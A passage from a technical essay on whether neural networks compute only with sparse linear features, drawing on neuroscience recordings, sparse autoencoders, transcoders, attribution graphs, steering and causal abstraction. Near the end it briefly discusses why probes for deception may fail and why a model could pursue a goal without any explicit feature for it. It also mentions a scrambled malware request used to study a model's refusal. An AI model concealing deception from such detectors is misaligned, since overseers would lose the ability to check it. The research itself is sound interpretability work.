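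Bernardi and colleagues found such a compromise in the hippocampus and in two prefrontal areas. Several variables, including the hidden context, passed the cross-condition test, and a linear decoder could still read many other groupings of the conditions. This suggests that those variables have roughly constant directions, and that the interaction terms are strong enough to decode but too weak to obscure those directions. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) also reports neurons that mixed the positions of the player, the prey and the predator with gaze direction in people playing a pursuit game.

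### Before and after learning

Most of these recordings come from animals that already knew the task. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques starting on their first day of the task. The monkeys saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, square or diamond. They received a reward when blue was followed by a square or green by a diamond, so predicting the reward required computing the XOR of colour and shape. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, but as they learned, they increasingly looked away early on trials that would bring no reward.

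The researchers recorded 376 neurons during training and estimated how strongly each responded to colour, shape and their XOR. At first, they couldn't distinguish the distribution of these responses from the one predicted by a model in which every neuron mixes the three at random. By the end, the distribution had moved towards the one predicted by a model in which neurons respond only to the XOR. Decoders became worse at reading colour, shape and the shape's width, which was irrelevant to the task, but no worse at reading the XOR. Shattering dimensionality also fell.

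A neuron at the end of this process would still count as nonlinear in colour and shape, but it would be purely selective for the variable "a reward is coming". Whether mixing counts as nonlinear always depends on which variables the researcher chooses, as with black discs in Othello-GPT. What looks like an interaction between two variables may be a single feature when described with different ones.

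To test whether this feature reflects only the monkeys' anticipation of a reward, Wójcik and colleagues ran a second experiment. They added pink and khaki, which predicted the same outcomes as blue and green, and examined activity before the shape appeared. At first, neurons that distinguished blue from green had no consistent preference between pink and khaki (a correlation of $-0.15$, not significant). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked much better on the other pair than before. Ordinary decoding of the distinction was equally good before and after learning, so a standard probe would have missed this change in the format of the information.

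These results seem to contradict those of Rigotti and colleagues, who found maximal dimensionality in trained monkeys. Wójcik and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference. They trained their animals on the whole task from the first session, and the width of the shapes never mattered. Other experiments build up a task from parts or switch between blocks in which different things matter, which may lead the brain to keep more of them available.

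Neuroscientists also disagree about whether neurons mix variables at random or fall into distinct types. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues, 2022) analysed 20,000 neurons from a frontal area in mice and found response profiles that recurred across animals, with separate groups of neurons for stimulus, choice and action. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* compared areas across the cortex and found distinct types only in a few primary sensory areas. Shattering dimensionality was close to its maximum in every area, including those.

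This dispute matters for interpreting single neurons, but less for linear coding, which works with either pure or linear mixed neurons. The choice made little difference in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, where Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that their earlier account of how decision signals differ between layers of the mouse cortex, which assumed one variable per neuron, held up when they let each neuron encode several.

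### Can each combination be a feature?

A defender of sparse linear coding can accept nonlinear mixing and treat each combination as another feature, so that $w$ is the atom for "$a$ and $b$". Combinations are even sparser than their parts. If all 24 conditions in the memory task are equally common, C is the first object on 1 in 4 trials, 1 in 8 trials are recognition trials with C first, and each full condition occurs on 1 in 24.

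But the recordings don't determine which combinations a dictionary should include. One dictionary could have 10 atoms for the single properties (four first objects, four second objects and two tasks), 28 for the possible pairs and 24 for the full conditions, with 7 of these 62 atoms active on each trial. Another could have only the 24 atoms for the full conditions, with one active on each trial. The average responses fill 24 dimensions, and both dictionaries reproduce them exactly. The smaller dictionary is also sparser, but because it has one atom per data point, it would fit any 24 responses. Sparse coding is therefore trivial to satisfy here, even though the responses are high-dimensional.

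The cross-condition test can rule out a dictionary in which every condition has its own unrelated atom. With such a dictionary, a decoder trained on some conditions would do no better than chance on the rest. In Bernardi and colleagues' task, decoders did better than chance, so some atoms must be shared between conditions.

In richer tasks, the list of features becomes unmanageably long, as it did with XORs. Ten variables with four values each have nearly 9.8 million combinations of one or more values, and if each combination had its own atom, 1,023 atoms would be active at any moment. A defender of sparse linear coding therefore has to say which combinations the brain represents.

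Listing only the combinations that the brain uses is more promising. After learning, the monkeys' prefrontal cortex mainly kept the one combination that predicted the reward. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes another good candidate, in mice that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to choose left or right. Some neurons responded to just one type of trial, and a relatively small number of them accurately represented the XOR that indicated the reward's location. Switching off the areas involved impaired the mice's choices, but this affects everything those areas do, not only the XOR.

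Counting a combination of task variables as a feature only if downstream neurons use it is awkward early in learning, when the population carries many combinations and the animal can't yet know which of them matter. On Fusi and colleagues' account, the unused combinations are valuable because downstream neurons may need them later. Under the strong version of the hypothesis, they would belong to the remainder, which is treated as noise, until downstream neurons began to use them. The same pattern of activity could then become a feature without changing. Nonlinear mixing may also have benefits that don't depend on downstream neurons reading the combinations. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that it protects information against noise, and predicts that it should occur even where no decision depends on a combination.

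### From brains to artificial networks

Brain recordings can't settle whether artificial networks compute only with sparse linear features. Testing that requires the complete activation, so that one can remove the part the features don't explain and run the rest of the network without it. Rigotti and colleagues had a small sample of neurons recorded in different sessions and couldn't rerun a trial.

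The firing rates of prefrontal neurons vary from trial to trial, so the neurons they signal to may be unable to use a weak interaction, whereas a language model computes essentially the same activation each time it receives the same text. An animal also keeps learning, so combinations it doesn't use now may be useful later, but researchers usually study a language model after its weights have stopped changing.

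Several of these studies include small artificial networks trained on the animals' tasks. Bernardi and colleagues found the same compromise between flexibility and generalisation in their simulated networks as in the monkeys. Wójcik and colleagues trained networks on the colour and shape task with a penalty on total activity. The networks ended up responding mainly to the XOR, though noise or different starting weights might have had the same effect as the penalty. Their task had only one rule to learn, and they mention earlier proposals that the prefrontal cortex would do better to stay high-dimensional in animals that have to switch between many conflicting tasks.

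## Can circuits and interventions be described wholly in terms of features?

In an artificial network, researchers can replace part of the computation with a description that uses features and check whether the rest still works. If the strong feature hypothesis is true, a good enough description should reproduce the network's output and predict the effect of changing a feature. The best descriptions so far do both only partly, and they leave some of the computation to terms that nobody can interpret.

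### Treating latents as parts of the network

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) described circuits in the small language model Pythia-70M in terms of features. They trained SAEs on the outputs of every attention layer and MLP, and on the residual stream. Since the latents and the error add up exactly to the activation, one can treat every latent and every error as a node in the network's computation.

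To find the nodes behind a behaviour, they used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured the model's preference $m$ for "are" over "is". A node matters if $m$ changes when the node takes the value it has on the other input. Testing every node separately would take too long, so they estimated the change from the slope of $m$:

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a).$$

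If a latent would fall from 3 to 0 and the slope is 0.2, the estimated change is $-0.6$. Assuming a constant slope made the estimates too small in the earliest layers, so they averaged the slope over ten points between the two values. They scored the links between nodes in a similar way and kept the nodes and links that exceeded a threshold, which together form a *sparse feature circuit*.

They tested a circuit $C$ by fixing every node outside it at its average value. If $m(M)$ is the whole model's result and $m(\emptyset)$ is the result with all nodes fixed, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

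$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because some of those nodes are error nodes, and each of these is a whole vector that can carry many variables at once. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream made performance collapse, while removing those for the MLPs and attention layers did less damage. The errors made up only 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations.

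Marks and colleagues examined one circuit of 86 nodes by hand. It handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer "managers". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the relative clause and carry that information there. However, the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance.

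The latents were also useful for changing a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, the classifier identified the profession 62 per cent of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87 per cent of the time. After a human removed the latents that seemed irrelevant to the task, accuracy rose to 88.5 per cent and the match with gender fell to 54 per cent. This is good evidence that some latents correspond to something the network uses, and the weak version of the hypothesis requires only that.

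### Replacing every MLP

SAEs describe what an activation contains, but not how an MLP computes it. A *transcoder* reads the same input as an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output from a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

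$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a_k,$$

where $a_k$ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer $k$.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with these features and left the attention layers alone. With 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because they included only those on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. An error at any layer can also change the answer. If replacing each MLP left the answer unchanged 96 per cent of the time, independently of the others, replacing all 17 would leave it unchanged about half the time. The description of each layer could therefore be quite good, but it is clearly not complete.

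The *local replacement model* for a single prompt adds each layer's error back as a constant and keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run, so it gives exactly the original output. A replacement model with no features would also do this, because the errors would then supply the MLPs' entire output. The exact match is therefore not evidence for the features.

Freezing these parts does make the links between features easy to calculate. A feature with strength $a_s$ and a weight of $w_{s\to t}$ on a later feature contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to the later feature's input, and these contributions add up to the total input. Ameisen and colleagues draw the contributions as an *attribution graph*, running from the tokens of the prompt to the predicted next token. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the predicted token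 stops when it reaches one.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The result supports the two-step account because the intervention changed features from the intermediate step about the state, whereas directly boosting the word "Sacramento" could produce the same answer without that step.

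Lindsey and colleagues estimate roughly that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful cases, they say, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples were therefore selected from the cases that worked.

### How much do the errors contribute?

Two scores measure how far an attribution graph depends on its error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens. Suppose the answer receives 80 per cent of its input from a feature and 20 per cent from an error node, and the feature receives half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The *completeness score* gives partial credit for nodes whose immediate inputs are mostly features, even if the path reaches an error node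 further back.

Longer paths lower the replacement score because errors can enter at each step. If a tenth of the input at every step comes from errors, 81 per cent of the influence remains after two steps, but only 66 per cent after four. Cross-layer features shorten the paths: on one prompt, the average length was 2.3, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each cover a single layer. In a graph for another prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for cross-layer features and 0.37 for single-layer ones, although the completeness scores were nearly the same (0.80 and 0.78). A higher replacement score may therefore result from shorter paths rather than better features.

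The network doesn't always take the shorter route that a cross-layer graph shows. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the single-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, while the cross-layer graph collapses this chain into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also contains the chain, the simpler graph misdescribes the model.

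Work from 2026 has improved the scores, but errors remain. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers under one overall limit. On 100 prompts, with the total held at 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score from 0.577 with a fixed limit at each layer to 0.617. Completeness rose only from 0.894 to 0.902.

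Replacement models without any error terms can also come much closer to the original than 50 per cent. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time. That figure comes from the study's own prompts, at the positions chosen for analysis, so it shows that the features suffice for those tasks, not that they would suffice for ordinary text. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator and got pictures qualitatively the same as the originals, though not identical.

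### An error that matters and one that doesn't

The size of an error doesn't determine whether it is a problem for the strong version. Suppose that a dictionary has atoms along the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and that it describes the activation

$$h = (2,\ 1,\ 0.3) \quad\text{as}\quad 2d_1 + d_2, \qquad\text{leaving}\quad e = (0,\ 0,\ 0.3).$$

The error accounts for less than 2 per cent of the activation's squared length. Suppose also that the network answers "yes" if $r \cdot h$ is positive and "no" otherwise.

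If $r = (1, -1, 0)$, the result is 1 with or without the error. The third axis has no effect on the later layers, so the two atoms describe everything the network uses, and under the strong version the rest can count as noise. If $r = (1, -1, -5)$, the result is 1 without the error and $-0.5$ with it. Removing the error changes the answer from "no" to "yes", so the two atoms leave out something the network uses.

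That refutes the claim that these two atoms are enough, but the strong version could still hold with a third. Extra atoms might not help if the later layers used the error's length, as in the imaginary network that marked French text. An error node adds up everything the dictionary missed, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the error nodes in current graphs. A harmless error on one prompt is also weak evidence for the strong version, since the same error might matter on another prompt.

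In some graphs, errors obscure most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request for malware, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. They couldn't trace the source of the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. Such text is rare in the data used to train the features, which may explain the failure even if the model doesn't represent the text in an unusual format.

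### Do the replacements compute in the same way?

A replacement model could match the original's outputs but compute them differently. One can check for this by changing a feature in both models and comparing the results. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model on 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the observed effects. Some direct effects agree with the graph automatically because the experimenter fixes the activations that produce them, so effects that pass through several features are more informative.

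One layer after a change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged further in later layers, particularly in size. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but matched the responses less well, slightly so in direction and more so in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors explain much of the difference in size. If so, that part of the mismatch is a fault of the method. But the strong version of the hypothesis predicts that the right features would reproduce these effects, and nobody has found a set that does.

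Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested whether better reconstruction makes a replacement more faithful. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and passed the result through a trained linear map. The pruned neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore doesn't affect behaviour, and some reconstruction errors are as harmless as the strong version requires. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because their linear map was also trained to match the model's predictions.

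They also found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, between 58 and 83 per cent of feature activations came from features whose reading and writing directions were close to those of one neuron. These features responded to small changes in the input much as the original MLP did. The other features matched the MLP's responses less closely and varied more between training runs. Two transcoders with about 32,000 features each shared 9,800 of them, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. Two with a million features each shared 22,000, of which 10,500 matched neurons. More than half of the shared features at the larger width therefore did not match neurons, so it would be premature to dismiss such features as accidents of training.

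A neuron's writing vector is a fixed direction, so a network that computed with a few neurons at a time would fit the strong version well. But a neuron's meaning often depends on how active it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when the neurons were near their maximum activation, and much less so at ordinary activations. Smith's warning about judging a latent by its strongest examples therefore applies to neurons too.

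### Parts of the computation outside the graph

Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they explain what information moved between tokens but not why. When a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph for this prompt shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt".

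Features could describe this step in principle. Leaving normalisation aside, an attention head compares the activations $h$ and $h'$ at two tokens by computing $h^\top M h'$ for some fixed matrix $M$. If the activations are sums of atoms with strengths $f_i$ and $f'_j$, this is

$$h^\top M h' = \sum_{i,j} f_i f'_j\,(d_i^\top M d_j).$$

Apart from the constants and errors in each activation, the feature strengths determine the result, as the strong version of the hypothesis requires. But if 100 features are active at each token, an analysis must consider 10,000 feature pairs for each head and each pair of tokens. The gap in the graphs comes mainly from this practical difficulty, so it is poor evidence against the hypothesis.

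Inactive features are another omission. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include an inactive feature, but there are tens of millions of those. Ameisen and colleagues find the relevant ones by comparing prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin".

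The graphs also depend on people to group features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. To deal with this, the researchers combine similar features into "supernodes", such as "Texas" or "say a capital". People therefore read an explanation in terms of these groups, not the features that the transcoder found.

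### When the same vector has different effects

Steering seems to offer a simpler test because it needs only one direction, not a complete dictionary. The simplest prediction is that adding a vector has the same effect in every context, in proportion to the amount added. The strong version doesn't require this, because it allows the effect to depend on which other features are active.

The simple prediction often fails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the reliability of steering depends heavily on the behaviour and the dataset, and that steering fails altogether for some behaviours. A vector that works on average may do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. It may also stop working when the wording of the prompt changes.

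The later study looks for the reasons in the geometry of the activations. It uses Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality, in which every question has two possible answers. The steering vector $v$ is the average difference between the activations for answers that match the behaviour and those that don't. The study finds that steering is more reliable when the individual differences point in similar directions, and also when the two groups of activations overlap less along $v$.

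It makes sense that agreement between the differences matters. If the differences $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ all have length 1, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(\delta_i, v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\delta_i \cdot v}{\|v\|} = \frac{v \cdot v}{\|v\|} = \|v\|,$$

so the length of the average measures how well it represents the individual cases. If they all agree, the length is 1. If half point along one axis and half along another at right angles, $v$ is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, with a length of 0.71. If half point one way and half the opposite way, $v$ is zero.

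The study concludes that a single added vector is too simple to capture behaviours that models often represent nonlinearly. That is one possible explanation, but the example with two axes is also consistent with the strong version of the hypothesis. In that example, the behaviour depends on two atoms, each relevant to half of the questions, and the researcher has averaged them. "Corrigibility" or "agreeableness" may well name several features, as "refusal" seems to. Low agreement shows that one vector summarises the behaviour poorly, but the activations could still be sparse sums of atoms.

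Even in a completely linear network, steering can have the opposite of its intended effect if the vector contains an unintended component. Suppose the training examples gave $v$ a component that favours the answer labelled "A". The intended component adds 1 to the log-odds of the answer that matches the intended behaviour, and the extra component adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "A". Steering then raises the matching answer's log-odds by 2.5 when that answer is "A" and lowers them by 0.5 when it is "B". If the labels are evenly distributed, the average effect is the intended 1, although steering makes the matching answer less likely on half of the questions.

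An effect that is constant in log-odds can look variable when measured in probabilities. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but one of 98 per cent only to about 99 per cent. This could explain why steering seems to do little on some inputs, but not why it sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect.

The study also compares vectors produced from training prompts written in seven different ways. For the same behaviour, the vectors had clearly different directions, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Finding a direction that works therefore doesn't show that it is *the* direction the model uses.

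### SAE latents as steering vectors

If SAEs recovered the features a network computes with, their latents should make good steering vectors. *AxBench* (Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them with simpler methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model judges whether each steered answer expresses the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that edits activations, and fine-tuning came next. SAEs weren't competitive, and they also did poorly at detecting concepts, where one of the best methods was to take the difference between the average activations on text with and without the concept.

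Prompting and fine-tuning can change many activations at many layers, so their success is no evidence against linear features. Comparing SAE features with other single vectors is more relevant. Linear probes and differences between average activations both use labelled examples. When either detects a concept better than an SAE feature does, this suggests that the model has a useful direction that the SAE missed or split up. That is evidence against the SAE more than against the strong version of the hypothesis.

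### Success without use, failure without falsity

Steering can bypass a network's normal computation by pushing a feature outside its usual range. Suppose a feature's strength $f$ stays between 0 and 2 on ordinary text, and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f - 5)$, which is always 0 in that range. If a researcher raises $f$ to 10, the neuron's output jumps to 5 and may change the answer. Raising the feature is sufficient to produce this effect, but the effect is unrelated to the feature's role on ordinary text.

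Successful interventions often set features to unusual values. To suppress a feature's effect, Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set it to a negative multiple of its original strength, although zero should be enough to switch it off. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps working unless they overcompensate. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with places that weren't American states, some replacements also needed larger values. Both experiments give good evidence that the feature directions are relevant, but they don't show that the model's calculation runs wholly through them.

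Steering too strongly can also make a correct vector fail. Many models rescale each activation to a standard length before using it. Suppose the rest of the activation has length 10 and we add a vector at right angles to it. If the added vector also has length 10, rescaling the total to 10 shrinks the rest to about 7.1. If the added vector has length 30, the rest shrinks to about 3.2, and the model loses much of the information it needs to write a sensible answer. We would therefore expect worse text at high steering strengths even if the vector were exactly right.

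A more informative test would keep the change within the feature's normal range, predict its size from the other active features, and check the prediction in new contexts. If the prediction failed even after researchers had corrected the vector for unrelated features, the failure would be much harder to blame on the method. The experiments on circular features and the number helix come closer to this standard than most steering studies do, because they specify in advance where each value should lie.

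### Why causal tests need a restriction

Researchers can also intervene without assuming that a feature is a single direction. In *causal abstraction*, they propose an algorithm that the network might carry out and a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then use the map to change the activations so that one variable takes the value it has on a different input, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. This test might seem able to find features in any format, and so to settle whether all of them are linear.

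Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map between a network and an algorithm can be any nonlinear function, then under fairly mild conditions it can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. Finding a match is therefore not enough to show which algorithm a network implements.

A small case shows how. Suppose that a network computes the XOR of two features, $a$ and $b$. We claim that it first computes $z$, which is 1 if both are present, and then answers "yes" if at least one feature is present and $z$ is 0. After the first step, the algorithm's state is $(a, b, z)$. Only four of the eight possible states occur on real inputs. The other four arise when we take $z$ from a different input:

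| State created by the swap | Answer the algorithm gives |
|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | no |
| $(0, 1, 1)$ | no |
| $(1, 0, 1)$ | no |
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | yes |

No real input produces these states, so an unrestricted map can assign them to any activations not already assigned to another state. We choose three activations for which the later layers output "no" and one for which they output "yes". The network then passes every test, whether or not it computes $z$. The same method would work for an algorithm that starts by checking whether neither feature is present. The method requires only that the four real inputs have different activations and that the later layers can produce both outputs.

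Sutter and colleagues demonstrated the problem on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough map, the interventions matched the proposed algorithm 100 per cent of the time, because the map supplied the computation that the models lacked.

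A linear map removes most of this freedom. If $z$ has to lie along a fixed direction, then changing $z$ from 0 to 1 means adding the same vector to every activation. The researcher can no longer choose a convenient new activation for each original one. Whether the network then gives the right answer depends on its weights, so a successful test is evidence about the network.

Restricting the test to linear maps makes it informative, but the test can't justify that restriction. If a linear map fails, the network may not carry out the algorithm, or it may carry it out with variables in a nonlinear format. Researchers can't find out which is true by allowing nonlinear maps, because that would make the test uninformative again. And if they consider only linear maps, their successes will have the same selection bias as those of linear probes.

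Linearity isn't the only restriction that could keep an edit from doing a network's computation for it. The onion representations in small recurrent networks aren't linear, yet the edits that revealed them used a simple rule, with one vector per token and one scale per position, so they could do little of the computation themselves. Researchers could compare restricted nonlinear maps of this kind with linear maps of similar complexity, and test both on held-out inputs. The test would rule out a map that merely memorises cases, but not a flexible map that has learned to do the task itself, so researchers would still need to justify the limit on complexity in some other way.

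## Must a network represent everything it computes?

Causal tests like these start from a variable and check whether the network represents it. But a network might do something correctly without any internal state that represents the knowledge involved, and no search for features, linear or nonlinear, would find that knowledge. Smith raises this possibility as an objection to the strong hypothesis, and it would remain even if every representation found were linear. In his later review, he called it one of the most lasting parts of his essay, though he admitted that it comes almost directly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

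### Explicit and tacit representation

In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Dennett attacked the slogan "no computation without representation". The slogan fits the view that thinking means applying rules to symbols in the brain, which Spitzer calls the classical view in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). On this view, a mind infers "Socrates is short" from "Socrates is short and Socrates is ugly" as a logician would, by taking apart a sentence-like structure.

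A representation is *explicit* if some physical item in a relevant part of the system codes for the thing represented, as a cell in a spreadsheet codes for a price. An atom would be explicit in this sense. Knowledge is *tacit* if it shows in what the system does but no separate item stands for it. A pocket calculator explicitly represents the two numbers someone types in, but it needn't contain a statement that their order doesn't matter in multiplication, because its circuits give the same answer either way. In another of Dennett's examples, a programmer complains that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The complaint may be accurate, and may help people beat the program, although nothing in the code stands for getting the queen out early.

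Spitzer discusses an example that the philosopher Andy Clark took from Barbara Webb's research on crickets. A female cricket finds a male of her species by his song. Her tracheal tube is built to transmit songs of the right frequency, and each burst of song makes her turn and walk a little way, so the repetition corrects her course. She doesn't need separate steps to recognise the song, work out where it comes from and plan a route. Clark concludes that she manages without anything worth calling an internal representation.

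Spitzer disagrees, because she thinks anything that conveys information about the environment is some sort of representation. She concludes that AI researchers should study tacit representations rather than give up on representation. If we use the word that broadly, Dennett's slogan is true almost by definition. The strong feature hypothesis is the more specific claim that a network's representations are explicit and all have the same format.

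### A chessboard in the head

To explain how a chess player finds a legal move, we might suppose that the player has an internal representation of the board. Researchers did find one in Othello-GPT, which plays a similar game. But *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues, following Dennett, that the player must still find a legal move on the internal board, which is much the same problem. We could add an explicit rule for how knights move, but something still has to look up the rule and apply it. If that always took another explicit rule, the player would never get to move, so the explanation must end in a mechanism that acts without consulting an explicit rule.

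This regress proves that some knowledge is tacit, but not how much. Every computer program ultimately runs on circuits that work without instructions for their own operation, yet programmers can still understand the program through its variables. A game-playing network might likewise have explicit variables for everything except trivial steps such as adding and applying a threshold. The regress is also compatible with a network that represents only the board explicitly and chooses its move with a tangle of heuristics.

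Smith uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, as an example of a system that explicitly represents only part of what determines its play. Its neural network evaluates positions, and some information about a position's strength can be read off that network. But much of AlphaZero's skill comes from searching through possible continuations. If it chooses move A over move B because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no state that encodes the reason.

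A much smaller search shows what is missing. Suppose that the opponent has three replies to each move, which leave AlphaZero with the following chances of winning:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Move B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A program that assumes its opponent will make the best reply will choose A. (AlphaZero's own search is more complicated.) The program explicitly stores every number in the table and its final choice. It doesn't store the reason for the choice, which is that a single reply defeats B, although this follows from the numbers. In a deep search, the reason is spread over a huge number of positions. Smith grants that some variable probably has to represent the choice, as the refusal direction does in chat models, but this variable doesn't contain the reasons.

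The example is limited because ordinary program code, not the neural network, runs AlphaZero's search. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and uses AlphaZero only as a clear case of tacit computation. When a reader suggested identifying such cases by how hard a function is to learn, he replied that difficulty is a property of the task, while a computation is explicit or tacit because of how it is implemented. Two programs could rank chess moves identically, one using an explicit rule and the other a search.

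### What an Arabic feature leaves unexplained

Finding an explicit feature can also postpone an explanation. Suppose a language model has an atom that is active on Arabic text. Smith asks how far "with an Arabic feature" explains how the model recognises Arabic. The feature might only detect letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also respond to grammar, which would be much harder to explain. The two would look the same on most Arabic text, but a letter detector would also respond to Persian, which uses nearly the same letters, and would miss Arabic written in Latin letters. Telling them apart requires studying what activates the atom, including the weights in earlier layers.

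Smith came to think the regress was probably always a fatal objection to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. He compares these versions to the homunculus fallacy, which explains how a person understands something by imagining a smaller person inside who understands it.

A defender of monosemanticity could make the weaker claim that each atom has a single meaning people can understand, and that this meaning comes only from how the network produces and uses the atom. The regress doesn't refute this claim, but the claim loses much of monosemanticity's appeal, because a list of the texts that activate an atom would no longer be enough to establish its meaning.

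### Knowledge in the weights

The strong hypothesis often comes with the claim that a complete catalogue of features would explain a network's whole computation. The argument from tacit knowledge counts heavily against this claim. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that every state passed between layers is a sparse sum of atoms, because a defender of that claim can accept that a network has tacit knowledge and say that this knowledge is stored in the weights.

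Take the rule for how knights move. Suppose that one layer has an atom for each of the 64 squares where a knight could stand, and the next has an atom for each square it could move to on an empty board. A 64-by-64 matrix $K$ connects them:

$$K_{ts} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if a knight can move from } s \text{ to } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When a knight is on d4, one atom is active in the first layer and eight are active in the next, for b3, b5, c2, c6, e2, e6, f3 and f5. Both states are sparse sums of atoms, as the strong version requires, and the network always gives the right moves. But the rule that knights move two squares one way and one square at right angles is in the pattern of the matrix's 336 ones, and none of the 128 atoms stands for it.

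This reply works, and the strong version remains testable. If a computation takes several layers, each layer still has to pass its results to the next through the activations, and the strong version requires those results to be sparse sums of atoms. A network can keep its rules in the weights, but if it passed on a variable in some other format, the strong version would be false.

However, the reply concedes that a complete list of atoms leaves out how the network gets from one to the next, and it accepts Smith's objection to Olah's estimate of how many features SAEs had missed. It also removes the basis for enumerative safety, because if a network can apply the rule for how knights move without an atom for that rule, it may also pursue a goal without an atom for the goal. Smith compares this to animals, many of which spread their genes effectively through a large number of separate behaviours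 without representing that aim anywhere.

In a discussion of deception detectors, Smith has since warned against assuming that every state researchers care about has something like the refusal direction. He thinks a probe trained to detect a particular unwanted behaviour may still work even if no direction corresponds neatly to that behaviour. An explicit representation of deception would therefore be useful to find, but failing to find one would not show that a model isn't deceptive.

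### Taking the weights apart

If some of a network's knowledge lies in its weights, researchers could try to decompose the weights instead of the activations. *Parameter decomposition* splits the weights into parts that add up to the original weights, so that the network needs only a few of the parts on any one input.

The triangle of three features in a plane can illustrate the idea. The matrix that reads the features back is

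$$W^\top = e_1u_1^\top + e_2u_2^\top + e_3u_3^\top,$$

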